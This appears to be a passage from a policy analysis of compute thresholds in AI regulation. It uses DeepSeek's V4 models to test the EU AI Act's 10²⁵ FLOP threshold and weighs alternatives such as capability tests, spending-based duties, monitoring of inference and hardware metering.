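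Published estimates for V3 and R1 range from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a spread of a fifth. A similar spread would put V4-Pro between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. Nearly everything the simple rule omits raises the total, so V4-Pro is probably slightly above the threshold. But the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so DeepSeek could in good faith report a total on either side of the threshold.

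DeepSeek could narrow the range by disclosing the operations per token at each text length, the number of tokens in post-training, and how much private synthetic data it made. Alternatively, it could multiply its chip-hours by the speed the chips actually reached, leaving out recomputation. The Commission would still have to decide whether the specialists count.

The Act's routine documentation requirements may not produce those records. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation, which covers computational resources, unless the model has systemic risk. If V4-Pro's licence meets the Act's conditions for this exemption, DeepSeek would have to keep that documentation only if the model were already above the threshold, even though the documentation could be what shows that it is. The Commission can investigate, but it would need a reason to open an investigation.

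Crossing the threshold might change little for V4-Pro. DeepSeek could argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, citing its own estimate that it trails them by three to six months. If V4-Pro's training compute turned out to be below the threshold, the same estimate would make it harder for the Commission to designate the model on capability, though the Commission could still cite the model's impact.

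DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash is even harder to place relative to the threshold. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on its launch, reports that it has 552 billion parameters, but estimating its training compute also requires the number active per token. If it activated the same share of its parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on as much text, the total would be about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), covers an encoder-decoder design and a component for images, so the six-operations rule may estimate its compute poorly.

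### The higher threshold in two American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. V4-Pro would need roughly ten times its pre-training compute to reach that threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

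The distillation clause in that earlier version took nearly the opposite approach to the EU's, making the student's status depend on the teacher's. A small training run could not by itself take a distilled model outside the law. But a regulator would have to prove which teacher the developer used, and the public evidence for 2026's accusations comes mostly from the companies making them. The money limit could also exempt efficient developers. The official training of V3 cost $5.576 million, just above the limit.

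### The case against compute as a proxy

R1 is the best evidence that efficiency undermines the European threshold. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. R1 matched it in mathematics four months later with about 4 × 10²⁴. Matching o1's capabilities with 10²⁵ FLOP should have taken about 15 months if efficiency triples each year, or about seven if it improves tenfold. The threshold therefore probably separated two models that were equally capable in mathematics, although R1 did much worse on factual recall.

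DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, when given a large thinking budget, performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests. Its pre-training used a quarter of the compute specified by the European threshold. A regulator relying on compute alone would give it less attention than V4-Pro, though both can be dangerous in any task that depends mainly on reasoning.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, reject the idea that danger depends mainly on training compute. They note that Ukraine's military runs models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia computers about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers also built Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Such systems use too little compute for any plausible threshold to cover them.

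Those examples count against export controls that aim to prevent every military use of AI. They are weaker evidence against the AI Act, whose systemic-risk duties cover only dangers specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A targeting program needs a different kind of regulation, whether or not the threshold for language models changes.

Gupta and Reddie argue that a compute threshold is easy to bargain away because it does not define the harm it should prevent. Within four months of issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. The government later allowed H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. The European threshold has so far survived a round of amendments unchanged, though the Commission has enforced it with fines only since August 2026, so the law has hardly faced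 the pressure that Gupta and Reddie describe.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts three assumptions behind the European rule: that compute can be measured reliably, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so. Ansari also points out that the EU relies on the developer's own figures. V4-Pro illustrates the problem with the first assumption, even if its developer is honest, because different reasonable choices about what to count put the model above or below the threshold. R1 illustrates the problem with the second assumption.

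Two opposite trends work against the third assumption. Developers use more compute each year, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional, while better methods let other models fall below it. One proposal that Ansari cites would raise the threshold to 10²⁶. This would ease the first problem but worsen the second, since V4-Pro would then be as clearly exempt as V3.

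### What the threshold still does

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the most capable models still use the most compute, and the figures support them. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is more than six times the European threshold, and GPT-6 Astra's training run probably used more than 20 times the threshold. DeepSeek's own comparisons put V4-Pro behind the leading models, and V4-Flash trails V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. More training compute still seems to bring broader ability, even where a smaller model can match a larger one's reasoning scores.

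The threshold is reasonably good at identifying developers who may encounter unfamiliar dangers first. It is worse at identifying everyone who has a known dangerous capability, because the performance effect helps the largest spenders while the access effect lets others catch up. The AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" has the same limitation. The European Commission says the term does not refer to a fixed level and will change as the best models improve. A model could therefore meet the definition one year, and an equally capable model could fall outside it the next, although it would be no safer.

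A second defence of the threshold is that it is only a first filter. Developers can easily estimate compute before training, when nobody can yet test the model. If a weak model exceeds the threshold, the mistake is easy to correct, because its developer can present evidence and escape the duties. Efficient training causes the opposite mistake, in which a capable model falls below the threshold. Nobody has to notify the Commission of a surprisingly capable model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the Commission would have to notice the model and then use its power to designate it.

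Because V4-Flash has open weights, officials or independent researchers can download and test it without DeepSeek's permission. The Commission would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and wide use of a free model might be better grounds than its test scores. For a closed model below the threshold, officials would depend much more on the developer's cooperation.

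A third reply is that notice is useful even if the capability later spreads. Suppose a leading developer notifies the Commission before a three-month training run, and an open model matches the result about five months after release, as Cloutier and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5. Officials would have at least eight months from the notification to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws the new model could exploit. If the open model arrived after four months, as R1 did after o1, they would have at least seven.

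The warning is useful only if the developer discovers and reports the danger and someone acts on the report. Officials would learn the most after training, when the developer can test the model, but by then only four or five months would remain. Still, this defence remains more plausible under rapid efficiency gains than the claim that the threshold keeps dangerous capabilities contained, because it requires only that leading developers stay ahead for a while.

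### Remedies and their costs

*Capability tests* address the weakness most directly. Gupta and Reddie want governments to define AI weaponization by a system's use or by what it can immediately do, and to measure this with regularly updated adversarial tests. Regulators could then apply the same rules to V4-Flash and GPT-5.2 if the two models were equally able to help with a cyberattack. The AI Act already allows part of this, since the Commission can add benchmarks to the Act's criteria.

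DeepSeek adopted a version of the idea in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) reports for Yicai that the company will compare each model with its rivals in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

| Level | Capability in an area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
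| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety tests |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading models | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | Evidence of an adequate safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek tests its models without the safeguards that run on its servers, because people who download the weights do not get those safeguards. The policy does not depend on training compute, so greater efficiency does not weaken it. But its requirements loosen whenever a rival publishes a stronger open model, even if releasing that model was a mistake, because more of DeepSeek's models then fall into L1. DeepSeek's employees also run the committee, and Liu questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

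Tests have other drawbacks. A developer can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, so the results come late. The results also depend on how much inference compute the tester uses. V4-Flash, for example, needs a large thinking budget to do as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tests. A regulator that tests with little compute could therefore declare a model safe even though a determined user could get more out of it. Developers can also train for known tests, so regulators have to keep paying experts to write new ones.

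Duties on companies would apply to everything a large developer makes. They could depend on research spending or revenue instead of the compute used for one model. California's law partly takes this approach by reserving certain duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Spending would have been a better guide to OpenAI than training compute in 2025, when GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but the company's research budget grew. A spending test would also remove arguments about which model's total should include the compute used for specialist models and synthetic text.

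Efficient companies also tend to spend less. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek used about a twentieth of the leading American companies' compute, so a spending threshold set for those companies would miss it. Lowering the threshold would cover many companies whose products are harmless. Regulators would also need reliable company accounts, because outside estimates of how many chips DeepSeek has differ by tens of thousands.

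*Monitoring inference* would track AI capability at the point of use. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates using these records as possible now and checking the identity of large customers as possible soon. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also split a job between providers or buy their own machines.

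Such monitoring would work best against large-scale uses, like running thousands of automated hackers at once. A person who needs a few thousand answers from an open model can rent 16 chips, which looks like ordinary business. Finding that person would require inspecting what customers ask, which would greatly reduce their privacy.

Chips could instead count their own operations. Ansari describes a design that puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If efficiency improved threefold a year over those 5.5 to 8 years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take between 1.5 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the time the meters were common. The 758 H100s that the American rule allows per data centre could complete the larger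 of those runs in about nine days at 40 percent of peak speed. Efficiency may not keep improving at that rate for so long, but a treaty that relies on metering large runs could come too late to control capabilities that already exist.

*Restrictions on algorithmic research* respond to this problem by trying to slow gains in efficiency. The proposed international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP includes them. V3, V4-Flash and V4-Pro would all exceed the cap, but later models with similar abilities might not, so the restrictions are meant to stop the research that would make those models possible.

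Restricting algorithmic research has much greater drawbacks than counting chips. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²¹ FLOP, about what one H100 can perform in a month, so inspectors would have to supervise individual researchers as well as large data centres. Governments would also have to decide which research to forbid, although a method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts can help both hospitals and attackers. Published methods would remain available, and a country that secretly cheated could gain an advantage that other countries would struggle to detect.

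The AI Act does not regulate this kind of research. It exempts models used only for research before release, and the Commission does not count toward the threshold any compute from experiments that produce only knowledge. A European developer can therefore use any amount of compute to find a more efficient method, then use that method to train a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.
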